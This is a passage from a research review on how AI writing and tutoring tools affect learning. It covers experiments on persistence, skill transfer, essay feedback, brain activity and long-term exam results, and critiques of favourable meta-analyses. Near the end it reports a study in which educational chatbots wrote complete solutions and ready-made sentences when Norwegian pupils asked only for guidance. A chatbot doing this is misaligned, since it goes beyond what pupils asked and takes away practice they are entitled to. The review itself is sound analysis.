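| Pupils' decisions | Read about ChatGPT's flaws | Read a general description |
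|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Pupils who had read about ChatGPT's flaws rejected its correct answers more often than the others did, but the groups showed no statistically significant difference in how often they accepted wrong ones. Over all eight puzzles, the pupils who had read about the flaws made the right decision 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. They also took no longer to decide. The text seems to have made them trust ChatGPT less in general, without getting them to follow its reasoning more closely.

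The sample was small, and pupils who read about the flaws did not feel significantly better informed than the others. The task was also low-stakes, because everyone entered the same draw for book vouchers however well they did. As with the pop-ups, a warning might work better when people have more reason to act on it.

Other experiments on tasks with right answers had mixed results. Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify geometric shapes with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it, according to TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an announcement by the research group behind the study. More thorough teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how pupils judged and followed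 up a language model's answers in a science task. Unlike a four-minute text, a workshop of that length leaves time to practise asking better questions.

### Limiting the tool or displaying its influence

Another approach is to restrict the tool, so that people have to think about when to use it. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 college students to write a short essay with no AI, limited access to Gemini 2.5 Flash, or unlimited access to it. Students with limited access could send at most three requests and got replies of no more than 100 words.

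Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. The other six students with unlimited access were unsure, which suggests that they had noticed the AI's part in the essay and that it bothered them, at least when they imagined handing it in. Li and colleagues also found that people felt less ownership of AI-drafted texts, but handing in an essay as one's own has higher stakes because a university might object.

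A difference of three students could easily be due to chance. The limited chatbot also had instructions to give only general guidance, so any effect could have come from the cap on requests, the shorter replies or the vaguer advice. The essays of students with unlimited access matched the chatbot's replies somewhat more closely (0.55 compared with 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match), but the difference was not statistically significant. Average grades were between 88% and 90% in all three groups.

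The cap may have made students choose their requests more carefully. Students with limited access used 35% of their requests for major revisions and 20% for minor ones such as synonyms, while students with unlimited access used 36% for minor revisions. But a cap also discourages exploration, because a student with three requests is unlikely to use one to find out whether the chatbot can imitate her style.

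Welzel and Vincent tried making the AI's influence visible. They built a text editor in which writers paste a chatbot's output, and bars beside the text show how closely the draft matches it, updating as the person types. This feedback is about the person's own draft, unlike a pop-up about what AI tends to do.

Four university students tried the editor, thinking aloud as they wrote three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. One saw a bar rise sharply after pasting in some AI text. Another tried to lower the bars. A third found that the match in structure was lower than expected, and the fourth decided there was room to rely on the AI more. Some of them learned something from the display, but it did not always make them want to use less AI.

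With four people and no comparison group, the researchers could not show that the editor improves anyone's writing or judgement. The students also knew they were being recorded, which would make most people more attentive. The bars measure similarity rather than harm. A writer can lower the wording score by swapping in synonyms while keeping an argument she would never have made herself.

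## Short experiments that test people after the tool is taken away

Researchers let people use an AI tool for a while, remove it, and compare their unaided work with that of people who never had it. The results conflict. People who had worked with AI help for ten to fifteen minutes solved fewer fraction problems once it was removed, and gave up on more of them. But people who practised writing cover letters with AI later wrote better ones without it.

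### What an unassisted test can measure

People usually do worse when they lose a useful tool, whatever has happened to their skills. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, therefore separates the immediate cost of removing a tool from the effect of having practised with it. The paper is about fact-checking, but the distinction applies equally well to writing. The tool-removal cost is the difference between people's scores with the tool and without it at the same point in time. The effect of practice is

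(average later score after practising with AI) − (average later score after another activity)

The later test should use new items and allow no AI help. It should also come after a delay, because a difference that appears immediately may soon fade.

The choice of comparison activity affects what these experiments can show. Suppose some trainees spend a morning practising office notices with AI, others practise by hand, and the rest do unrelated work. A week later, they all write a notice unaided. If their average scores are 62, 66 and 55, practising with AI taught people something, but less than practising by hand did. The first group might have scored 85 with the tool. Their writing still improved, but someone who saw only the fall from 85 to 62 might think that AI had harmed it.

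If AI users do worse than other participants minutes after the tool is taken away, they may have missed practice, but they may also be surprised, annoyed or less willing to make an effort. Only a second test, days or weeks later, would show whether the gap lasts.

### Giving up on fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

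The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with AI help on five questions and none on the last three. These are the results for the final problems, which everyone did alone:

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
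|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could pass this test by copying answers. The researchers kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the comparison group, so the comparison group lost more of its weakest members.

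In the second experiment, everyone took a short pretest without AI, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with worked solutions from the pretest and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case the change of screen was itself distracting. The gap between the groups shrank to six percentage points, which is less than a fifth of a problem per person on a test of three problems.

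Skipped problems explain only part of the difference. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others. If they had skipped as few problems as the others and solved 71% of the extra ones, they would have solved about 63% of all the problems instead of 57%, so skipping accounts for about six of the 17 points. The rest came from wrong answers, which may reflect weaker skill or less effort.

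Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who were never given AI. Those who had the AI but said they had not used it solved 89%.

People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that copying answers does the damage and that hints are harmless. Those who ignored the AI did the same work as the comparison group, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher. There were only 37 of them, so this may be chance. If it isn't, they were probably more able or more determined from the start. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but the pretest had only three easy problems. The solve rate of people who copied answers was 12 points lower than the comparison group's,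 and differences in ability or determination could explain much of that gap too.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slower and harder than before. People who rarely struggle through a problem may also never discover that they can. Either effect could wear off within the hour or build up over months of daily use. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which from their experiments, because they tested people immediately after removing the AI.

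Participants also knew they would lose nothing by skipping a problem or getting it wrong, so giving up may have been a reasonable use of their time. Someone who skips a fraction problem under those conditions might still persist with a difficult letter to a customer.

### Better cover letters with less work

The largest experiments on unaided writing had the opposite result. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. One group then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool that instantly revised text according to those principles. Another group rewrote it alone, and a third did not practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled and a bonus for good work.

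The people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group would have beaten about 65% of those who practised alone. The AI group also spent less time practising (3.7 minutes instead of 4.2), typed about a quarter as much and said they had made less effort. Of this group, 95% made at least one change to the AI's version.

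The researchers invited everyone back for another unaided test the next day, and 87% came. The advantage over practising alone remained, at 0.41 standard deviations. This rules out the possibility that people were just repeating phrases they had read a few minutes earlier, though a day is still a short delay.

When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% wrongly predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

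In another experiment, with 2,003 people, some participants did not practise but saw an AI-rewritten version of the letter that they could not edit. They did as well on the unaided test as people who had practised with the tool, and better than those who had practised alone, both on the day and a day later. They had also spent about two minutes less than the people who practised with AI. The benefit of practising with AI therefore seems to come from seeing a good example. The researchers did not tell participants that an AI had written the example, and an equally good one by a person might work as well.

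In a third experiment, Lira and colleagues compared the AI tool with 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. Nearly 3,000 people wrote a letter and returned the next day to improve it. Some used the AI tool, some had an editor's comments and rewritten version, and others could search Google for examples and tips. On the unaided test that followed, the AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the editors' group and 0.46 higher than the Google group.

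The win over the editors is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the scores measured how well a letter followed the five principles the AI tool had been built to apply. The scorer was also an AI model, GPT-4o, although its scores agreed fairly well with human ones. When other people read pairs of letters and chose the applicant they would rather interview, those who had practised with AI did no better than those who had worked with an editor. In the first experiment, readers slightly preferred the AI group's letters, choosing them 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone and 47% for those who had not practised.

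Li and colleagues suggested that people may overvalue AI help, but people can also undervalue it. Lira and colleagues asked another 150 people to imagine taking part in the experiment with the editors, where they could earn a bonus of up to a dollar. On average, they would have paid 38 cents for an editor's feedback and 28 cents for the AI's.

### Answers, examples and practice

People can learn how to write a letter by reading a finished one, but they can't learn how to do a calculation from its answer alone. A reader can compare a wordy paragraph with its shorter version and see what was cut. Knowing that (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 is 5/16 doesn't show the reader how to find a common denominator. Lira and colleagues make the same point, and doubt that their results would extend to maths or programming.

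The kind of help can matter within one subject too. Trattner describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in secondary-school maths, where unrestricted AI help during practice lowered pupils' later unaided scores. A version designed to guide pupils largely avoided this harm. The experiment is better evidence than Liu and colleagues' comparison of answers and hints, because their participants chose which to ask for.

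The comparison groups also differed. People who did fractions alone saw the correct solution after each mistake, up to 12 times. A day after practising, people who had rewritten a cover letter alone wrote only 0.05 standard deviations better than people who had not practised, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This made it easier for practice with AI to do better than practice alone in the cover letter experiment. However, four minutes of unguided rewriting may resemble the way many people practise.

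How closely the test resembled the practice is a less convincing explanation, because people were tested on the same kind of task they had practised, both with fractions and with cover letters. That resemblance does limit what we can conclude from the better letters. Someone who has learnt to shorten a cover letter may also write shorter emails, but the cover-letter experiments did not test that. They also did not test whether participants had become better at deciding what to say, since participants always started from a letter that someone else had written.

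In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied how much people work things out for themselves while help is available. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone for up to about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without simulated AI help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object.

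The researchers varied the price of a request. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in the middle phase. A request cost some people 0.1 points, or 1.5 cents, and others 0.18 points, or 2.7 cents. People made an average of 6.67 requests at the lower price and 3.33 at the higher price. We would expect this if people weigh effort and cost against reward, and in most everyday writing they pay nothing per request and spend only a few seconds typing it. But the experimental result is statistically weak. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur between 5% and 10% of the time.

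All three groups got faster and more accurate overall. In the final phase, the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had help. Those offered cheap help may have had less practice finding quick methods.

People who spent a larger share of their time working before they first asked for help improved more, but the number of requests they made did not predict improvement. In the researchers' model, an extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster solutions. As with the fractions, this does not prove that working alone caused the improvement, because people who enjoy puzzles may both wait longer to ask and learn more.

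In the cover letter experiment, people who only read an example learnt more than people who rewrote the letter themselves, so independent effort is not always necessary for learning. Effort probably matters more when the finished product does not reveal the steps that take skill. This is true of much writing, since a polished essay leaves out the arguments that the writer tried and dropped.

### Essay revision and "metacognitive laziness"

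Some researchers worry that people will rely on AI to plan, monitor and evaluate their work as well as write it. These activities are part of metacognition, which means thinking about one's own thinking. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses "metacognitive laziness" to mean a dependence on AI in which people hand over this thinking and connect it less well to the task.

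Researchers asked 117 university students to read about AI and teaching methods, then write an essay in English, their second language, on education in 2035. The students had up to two hours to read and write, and another hour to revise. The researchers randomly assigned them to revise with ChatGPT, with an experienced writing teacher on live chat, with software that gave feedback on things like grammar and structure, or with no extra help.

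Essays revised with ChatGPT improved by about two points more than those in each of the other groups, including the group with the teacher. The researchers had set up ChatGPT to give advice rather than write the essay, but some students pasted in its example sentences to satisfy the marking criteria. The four groups later did about equally well on a ten-question test about AI in education and another about AI in healthcare.

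Fan and colleagues tested the students' knowledge of the subject but did not ask them to write anything afterwards without help, so the results cannot show whether their writing had got better or worse. Each group had only 25 to 35 students, so the tests could also have missed a moderate difference in what the students learnt.

The evidence for laziness comes from records of clicks, typing and mouse movements. Students with ChatGPT tended to switch between the chatbot and their essay. Students with no help more often moved between their essay, the reading material and the instructions. Those with a teacher more often moved between reading the instructions and evaluating their work.

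But the same records contain evidence against the label. Students with ChatGPT looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often than those with no help, and planned and monitored their work about as much. The researchers also put all conversation with ChatGPT into a single category, so if a student evaluated her essay by asking it whether her second paragraph met the criteria, they probably would not have counted that as evaluation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure designed to detect metacognitive laziness.

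*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) argues that handing over planning and evaluation could also make people less interested in the task, because they have a smaller part in it. Fan and colleagues found no significant difference in interest or enjoyment between their groups, but an hour of revising may be too short for people to get bored.

### Brain activity during essay writing

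*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) has attracted much more attention. It describes an experiment with 54 people, mostly students at universities around Boston, who each wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third used no tool. While they wrote, they wore a headset that recorded their brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG).

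The researchers estimated how strongly the activity at each EEG electrode was linked to activity at the others. The links were strongest and most widespread in people who wrote unaided, and weakest in those using ChatGPT. EEG readings should differ between composing an essay and pasting one in, and a difference measured while people are using the tool does not show what they can do later.

They also asked people to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. After the first session, none of the 18 ChatGPT users could do so correctly, compared with 16 of the 18 who had written unaided. In the second session, when people knew the question was coming, 14 of the ChatGPT users could, and 12 could in the third. The number for unaided writers stayed at 16. Most ChatGPT users could therefore remember a sentence when they had a reason to. In the first session, they probably hadn't paid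 much attention to the wording.

Only the optional fourth session, which 18 people attended, tested what happened when the tool was gone. Nine people who had always used ChatGPT had to write without it, and nine who had written unaided used it. The researchers had not told them about the swap, and everyone chose from topics they had already written about.

According to the paper's summary, the brain activity of the former ChatGPT users was between that of unaided writers in their first session and in their third. Missed practice may explain this, since they were writing their first unaided essay while the others had by then written three. The result is not evidence that they had lost an ability, because their activity was no lower than that of people writing unaided for the first time. Teachers also gave their essays fairly high scores, although knowing the topics may have helped the writers.

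The paper gives contradictory accounts of how well people remembered these last essays. In its account of the interviews, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users could quote their unaided essay correctly, while only one of the nine people newly using ChatGPT could quote theirs. If so, people no longer had trouble quoting their essays once they wrote without ChatGPT. But Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that the paper's discussion reports the opposite.

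Stanković and colleagues also calculate that a reliable comparison would have needed about 159 people, and note that some results for individual topics rest on two to four essays per group. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 tests would look significant even if the groups did not differ.

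The critics also argue that the weaker links between electrodes in the EEG results could reflect a different strategy, shifting attention or lower motivation rather than less thinking. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those who used no tool, which does not fit the idea that any outside help leaves people with a "cognitive debt".

Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment. The fourth session had no group that wrote unaided all four times, so we cannot separate the effects of earlier ChatGPT use from those of switching methods, returning to an old topic, or being the kind of person who comes back for an optional session.

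### Surprise, motivation and expecting to lose the tool

People who know they will soon have to work alone have a reason to learn while they still have help. Participants in the fraction experiments knew they would have AI for only some of the problems, but not when they would lose it. Those solving the logic puzzles knew they would have help only in the middle phase, and the final phase paid slightly more per puzzle. The puzzle solvers' later accuracy did not suffer, although those offered cheap help were slower.

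The results also varied with how people were paid. Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of performance, and those who had used AI gave up more often. Wu and colleagues and Lira and colleagues paid for good unaided work and found no drop in its quality among people who had used AI. This fits the idea that the drop on fractions was partly due to motivation. But the experiments also differed in task, type of help and length, so the pattern is only suggestive. A direct test would repeat the fraction experiment, warn half the participants that the AI was about to be removed, and pay half of each group for correct answers.

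If surprise and low motivation explain most of the drop, the drop should matter less in ordinary work. An office manager whose AI tool stops working may be irritated and write a curt email, but she will probably adjust within a couple of days. If missed practice explains the drop, it should last until she has practised. Trattner thinks the brief experiments on maths, reading and programming do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. Studies that follow students for weeks or months are better suited to detecting it.

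A small pilot study suggests that losing the tool can also affect people's confidence. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 13 Korean undergraduates write two short argumentative essays. Some could use ChatGPT for ideas, some for wording, some for both and some for neither. After each essay, the students rated their confidence in various aspects of their writing from 0 to 100.

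The four students with full AI help averaged 82, and the two with none averaged 62. All five who used AI only for wording became less confident between the first essay and the second, perhaps because they compared their own drafts with the AI's versions. Students in the AI groups also reported feeling anxious and uncertain when they had less help.

The groups had only two to five people, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The low average among students without AI came mainly from one student who was used to writing with it and found it hard to write alone. Song and colleagues measured only how confident the students felt, so we don't know whether that student's essays were any worse.

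## Studies of student writing over weeks and months

A study of Chinese secondary school students across nine subjects found that their homework improved when they started using AI, but their exam results fell sharply over the next two years. Few other studies have followed students' writing for more than a few weeks. The best of these mostly tested AI feedback on students' own writing, and the feedback either helped or made no clear difference. Nobody yet knows whether people who have AI write for them for months become worse writers.

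*Empirical Studies of Writing and Generative AI* (Anson and Cole, 2026) reports that there is no significant research on how students' use of AI for writing develops over their years at school. Good evidence on AI in education is scarce in general. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review, found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection. Of the 868 most recent papers, 201 compared groups in a way that could in principle show cause and effect, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard.

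The collection consists mainly of preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review, so it may miss good classroom studies that appeared only in journals. A language model did much of the initial screening and may have rejected some sound studies.

### Better homework, worse exams

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of data on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished the work 30% faster. But within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and university fell by 18% and 24%, and the full drop took about two years to appear, so an experiment lasting one term would have missed much of it.

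Students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare score changes between those who had started and those who had not. Suppose the first group's average falls from 70 to 60 while the second group's rises from 70 to 72. The estimated effect of AI is then −10 − 2, or −12 points. This method cancels out fixed differences between students, such as AI users having always been weaker, but not other changes that happen around the time a student starts using AI. For example, a student who is losing interest in school may start using AI for homework, and might have done worse in exams anyway.

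A study of online maths practice largely avoids this problem. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose work Walker and colleagues summarise, compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of getting text problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 70% right would get about 64%. A general loss of interest in maths should have affected both kinds of problem.

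The falling exam scores in China look more like missed learning than skill loss, since school courses keep introducing new material. Students may have learnt less because AI did the thinking, or just because they spent 30% less time on homework.

A single piece of homework has low stakes, while an entrance exam can decide where a student goes next. The students seem to have saved effort on homework and done worse on the exam as a result. We would expect this if low stakes make people rely on AI, but nobody stops students from using AI on homework, as they would in a closed-book exam. The study therefore cannot show that students would have relied on AI less if each piece of homework had mattered more.

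### Why a better essay may not mean a better writer

A mark for AI-assisted work reflects both what the student can do and what the tool adds. Suppose a student scores 62 on an essay she writes alone in September and 78 on one she writes with ChatGPT in December. If ChatGPT adds 16 points, she has not improved, and if it adds 20, she has got worse. Her teacher cannot tell which without a December essay she wrote alone.

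Several studies in the Stanford review found that gains in work done with AI did not carry over to work done without it. Chen and colleagues followed 155 American university students through a semester of a maths course in which some had an AI tutor that gave feedback on their written proofs. Early access to the tutor raised homework scores but had no significant effect on scores in exams taken without it.

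Lu and colleagues studied essays by 354 undergraduates in an economics course. Some of the teaching assistants marking the essays received AI-suggested comments, which they could use, change or ignore. Their students got more feedback and wrote better revisions, but did not score significantly higher on a later test. Good comments can improve an essay by telling the writer what to fix, even if she couldn't have found the problems herself.

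An experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the same pattern over a shorter period. Students who mainly had AI draft their essays produced better ones with it, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. An earlier edition of the Stanford review, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), also found that AI improved writing while students had access to it, but that effects were mixed once they worked without it.

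### Feedback on students' own writing

Students who get AI feedback still have to write, so they lose less practice than students who get a finished draft. In the largest trial, Ferman and colleagues gave pupils in Brazil automated feedback on their writing for a school year. Schechter and colleagues ran two studies of Coursemojo, a reading and writing tool that gives pupils questions and feedback on their answers. Meyer and colleagues compared feedback from GPT-4 with feedback from teachers.

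| Study | Students | AI help | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferman and colleagues | About 19,000 in Brazil | A year of feedback on writing | No feedback | Higher essay scores |
| Schechter and colleagues, Tennessee | 2,045 in grade 6 | Coursemojo in English lessons | Ordinary lessons | About 8 points higher on the state exam |
| Schechter and colleagues, Texas | 2,771 in grade 6 | Coursemojo in English lessons | Ordinary lessons | 10.5 points higher on the state exam |
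| Meyer and colleagues | 391 in Germany, grades 10 and 11 | Feedback on English essays | Teachers' feedback | No significant difference in revisions or later writing |

The Brazilian trial took place before ChatGPT existed, so pupils could hardly have had AI write their essays. Ferman and colleagues also randomly assigned who got feedback, which makes this the strongest evidence that automated feedback can improve pupils' own writing over a year. But the comparison group got no feedback, and almost any sensible comments might have helped more than none. A third group got feedback from both the software and human graders. Those pupils thought their feedback was better, but their essays improved no more than those of pupils who had only the software.

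Meyer and colleagues found that German pupils rated immediate AI feedback as more useful and motivating than teachers' feedback, but did not spend significantly longer revising or change significantly more of their text. This does not prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally good, but a study of 391 pupils would probably have detected a large difference.

The Coursemojo results come from state exams, which pupils take without the tool. However, the researchers did not assign Coursemojo at random, and schools that adopt a new tool may have keener teachers or more money. The exams also cover reading, so the gains may not reflect better writing. In Texas, pupils who used Coursemojo did no better than others on a separate standardised test. In Tennessee, those who used it more scored higher on the exams, but diligent pupils would probably use it more and do better anyway.

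### Writing in a second language

Many studies of AI in English classes compare an existing class that uses AI with another that does not. Massoud, Zhang and McQuilling (2026) used this design for two semesters with two first-year university classes in Japan that followed the same writing curriculum. Two semesters is long enough for habits to form. But with only one class in each group, researchers cannot easily separate the effect of ChatGPT from other differences between the classes, such as the mix of students. If two classes often finish the year five points apart because of such differences, a five-point advantage for the ChatGPT class would be weak evidence that ChatGPT helped, even with 200 students in each class.

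Shi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with automated writing evaluation, older software that marks errors and suggests corrections. The study examined the "ideal L2 writing self", a student's picture of the writer they want to become in their second language. Writing scores rose, but measures of motivation fell. Students' reflection papers showed overreliance on ChatGPT and a loss of creativity and agency, according to the abstract in Bury's forum post, *Comparing the effects of ChatGPT and automated writing evaluation on students’ writing*.

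John Kuti, a teacher who replied to the post, was sceptical. In one example, a student asked ChatGPT to correct the mistakes in a story, and Kuti said he wouldn't consider that feedback. If students handed in text that ChatGPT had corrected, their higher scores may reflect its English rather than their own. The students' lower motivation is harder to explain this way. A student who no longer hopes to write well in English has less reason to practise, so a small fall in motivation could do more harm over several years than during one course.

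Other studies have found different effects on motivation. Zare, Al-Issa and Ranjbaran Madiseh, in *Interacting with ChatGPT in essay writing*, found that working with ChatGPT made students more motivated to write argumentative essays in English. The effect lasted, but motivation had declined somewhat by a later measurement, so novelty may explain part of the initial rise.

In *Revising with Humans and AI*, students reported similar motivation and confidence whether they got feedback from a teacher, AI or both. The paper suggests that the larger benefits in earlier studies came from the more interactive teaching that accompanied AI, not from the feedback alone. This would also help explain why results vary so much between courses that all use ChatGPT.

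### Thirty-nine favourable meta-analyses

The meta-analyses of AI in education, which combine the results of many studies to estimate an average effect, are poor evidence of its benefits. All 39 report substantial benefits, according to *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026). But Patrick O'Neill, a professor at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws, including impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. Other researchers have cited these 14 papers more than 3,000 times.

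Many of the underlying studies did not measure how much AI helped. In one, nursing students who studied with an instructor and AI for three hours a week did better than students who had no study sessions. The extra teaching alone could explain that result. In another, students who chatted with a bot reported feeling less anxious, which is not a measure of learning.

A *Nature* journal published one of the 39 papers in May 2025 and retracted it almost a year later, after two Norwegian scholars complained.

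Even a careful meta-analysis can mislead if studies with disappointing results are never published. Suppose AI had no effect on writing and 200 teams tested it, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. By chance, about five would find a significant benefit and five a significant harm. If journals published only the five studies that found a benefit, a meta-analysis of them would show a clear improvement. O'Neill found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. He is now combining the results of better-designed experiments, and his findings so far are much less favourable.

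Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, objects to averaging results from such different uses of AI. A teacher who saw only the average for feedback tools and chatbots that write whole essays would not learn much about either.

In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) reviewed 70 studies and listed overreliance and weaker independent learning among the risks. Because they were looking for risks, their list does not show how often students are harmed.

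Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use consistently improves learning. They do not combine the results into a single average. Their conclusion agrees with the feedback trials, but much of the evidence for it comes from science and programming. They found no evidence on whether learning gains last long term. In a news report on the review, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) notes that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

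Deming (2026) recalls in *The education of an AI skeptic* that in January the few good studies he could find clearly showed that AI without guidelines or guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75 studies, most of them randomised, and they gave him some reason for optimism.

### Tools that make students plan

Some researchers have built writing tools that help students plan and question an argument. VISAR, for example, shows a map of an essay's claims, evidence and counterarguments beside the text, and editing either one updates the other. Its AI features suggest ways to develop an idea, or point out weak logic, missing evidence and possible objections. VISAR can also write a draft, which is deliberately rough so that students have something to revise.

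Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool*, tried the writing tool VISAR with 49 students in a first-year university writing course. Each of three classes used it for one week to rethink and revise argumentative essays that the students had already drafted on topics of their choice.

Yang and colleagues conclude that students given such a tool "naturally choose" the features that make them think. They base this on a log in which about 71% of student actions involved the map and only 6% were requests for a new AI draft. But most of the map actions were edits to text inside the map's boxes, which may change a single word, while a new draft can replace several paragraphs. The 6% amounts to 95 requests in 66 writing sessions, about 1.4 per session, so students did not avoid having AI write for them.

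An outside expert scored 37 essays that contained a substantial argument. Students who made more use of the prompts about evidence, logic and objections tended to state their claims more clearly, while those who requested more drafts tended to state them less clearly. The researchers suggest that requesting drafts may have replaced students' own reasoning. However, students struggling with their argument would also have had more reason to ask for a new draft.

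The study tested learning only with an eight-question quiz on how arguments work, and did not measure unaided writing. Fourteen students took the same quiz before and after using VISAR, and their average score rose from 5.8 to 7.5. No comparison group took the quiz without using VISAR, so the students may have improved because they remembered the questions or learnt from their ordinary lessons. Knowing that a claim needs evidence is also easier than finding good evidence for one's own claim. One student said she could now spot problems in her argument without VISAR, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a week is too short to show a lasting change.

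Among tools that ask questions instead of supplying text, Coursemojo has better evidence because pupils took their exams without it. Kao and colleagues, whose study is also in the Stanford review, tested ChatGPT's Study Mode with 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan. Pupils who received questions and feedback from it scored higher on argumentation than those who got feedback from classmates and those who got no extra help. But they were not significantly better at managing their own learning, the skill that planning tools are supposed to build.

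Chatbots designed for schools may still do pupils' writing for them. Anson and Cole describe Sørhaug's study of 108 conversations between Norwegian pupils and educational chatbots. When pupils asked for guidance, the chatbots often wrote complete solutions, and when pupils asked about structure, the chatbots supplied ready-made sentences. Few pupils tried to regain control by asking follow-up questions, such as what the chatbot had changed in their text.

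### When the work counts towards a grade

Anson and Cole summarise a study by Madsen-Hardy of 50 research papers from writing courses at an American university. Students could use AI for up to half of their text if they marked it in blue. Half of the papers included no AI text, and in most of the others, students worked short AI passages into their own writing. This restraint is consistent with the idea that people rely on AI less when the stakes are higher, since a graded research paper has higher stakes than an office email.

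There are other good explanations, however. These students had chosen experimental courses in which teachers helped them try out AI, and they may have been unusually thoughtful about it. They also had to mark the AI's sentences in blue for their teacher. Some may have avoided AI text because it would look bad, and others may have used it without marking it.

Liao had Taiwanese children in grades 3 to 5 keep handwritten diaries for 12 weeks, with an AI companion that suggested ideas and helped them look up Chinese characters. The stakes were presumably low, but during the weeks with AI, the children wrote longer entries with more varied ideas and became more curious about writing and more absorbed in it. Their long-term interest in writing did not significantly improve, so the novelty may have worn off.

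The children chose their own topics and wrote by hand, so the AI could not do the task for them. These two conditions may matter more than the stakes. Neither applies to an office manager writing a delivery email, because the job determines the topic and the tool can write the whole message.

None of these course studies varied whether the work counted towards the grade. A university could do this by letting students use AI for several essays and randomly choosing which of each student's essays would count. Teachers could then compare how much AI text students kept, how many features they tried, and how well they wrote without AI at the end of the course.

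## Records of how people actually use AI writing tools

Unlike marks, chat logs and keystroke records show what students typed into a chatbot. In the most detailed study, students who used a chatbot for an essay made, on average, fewer than three kinds of request each. Company data suggest that people who have used a chatbot for months work with it differently from newcomers, but not that anyone used a wider range of methods as they gained experience.

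### What 77 students asked for

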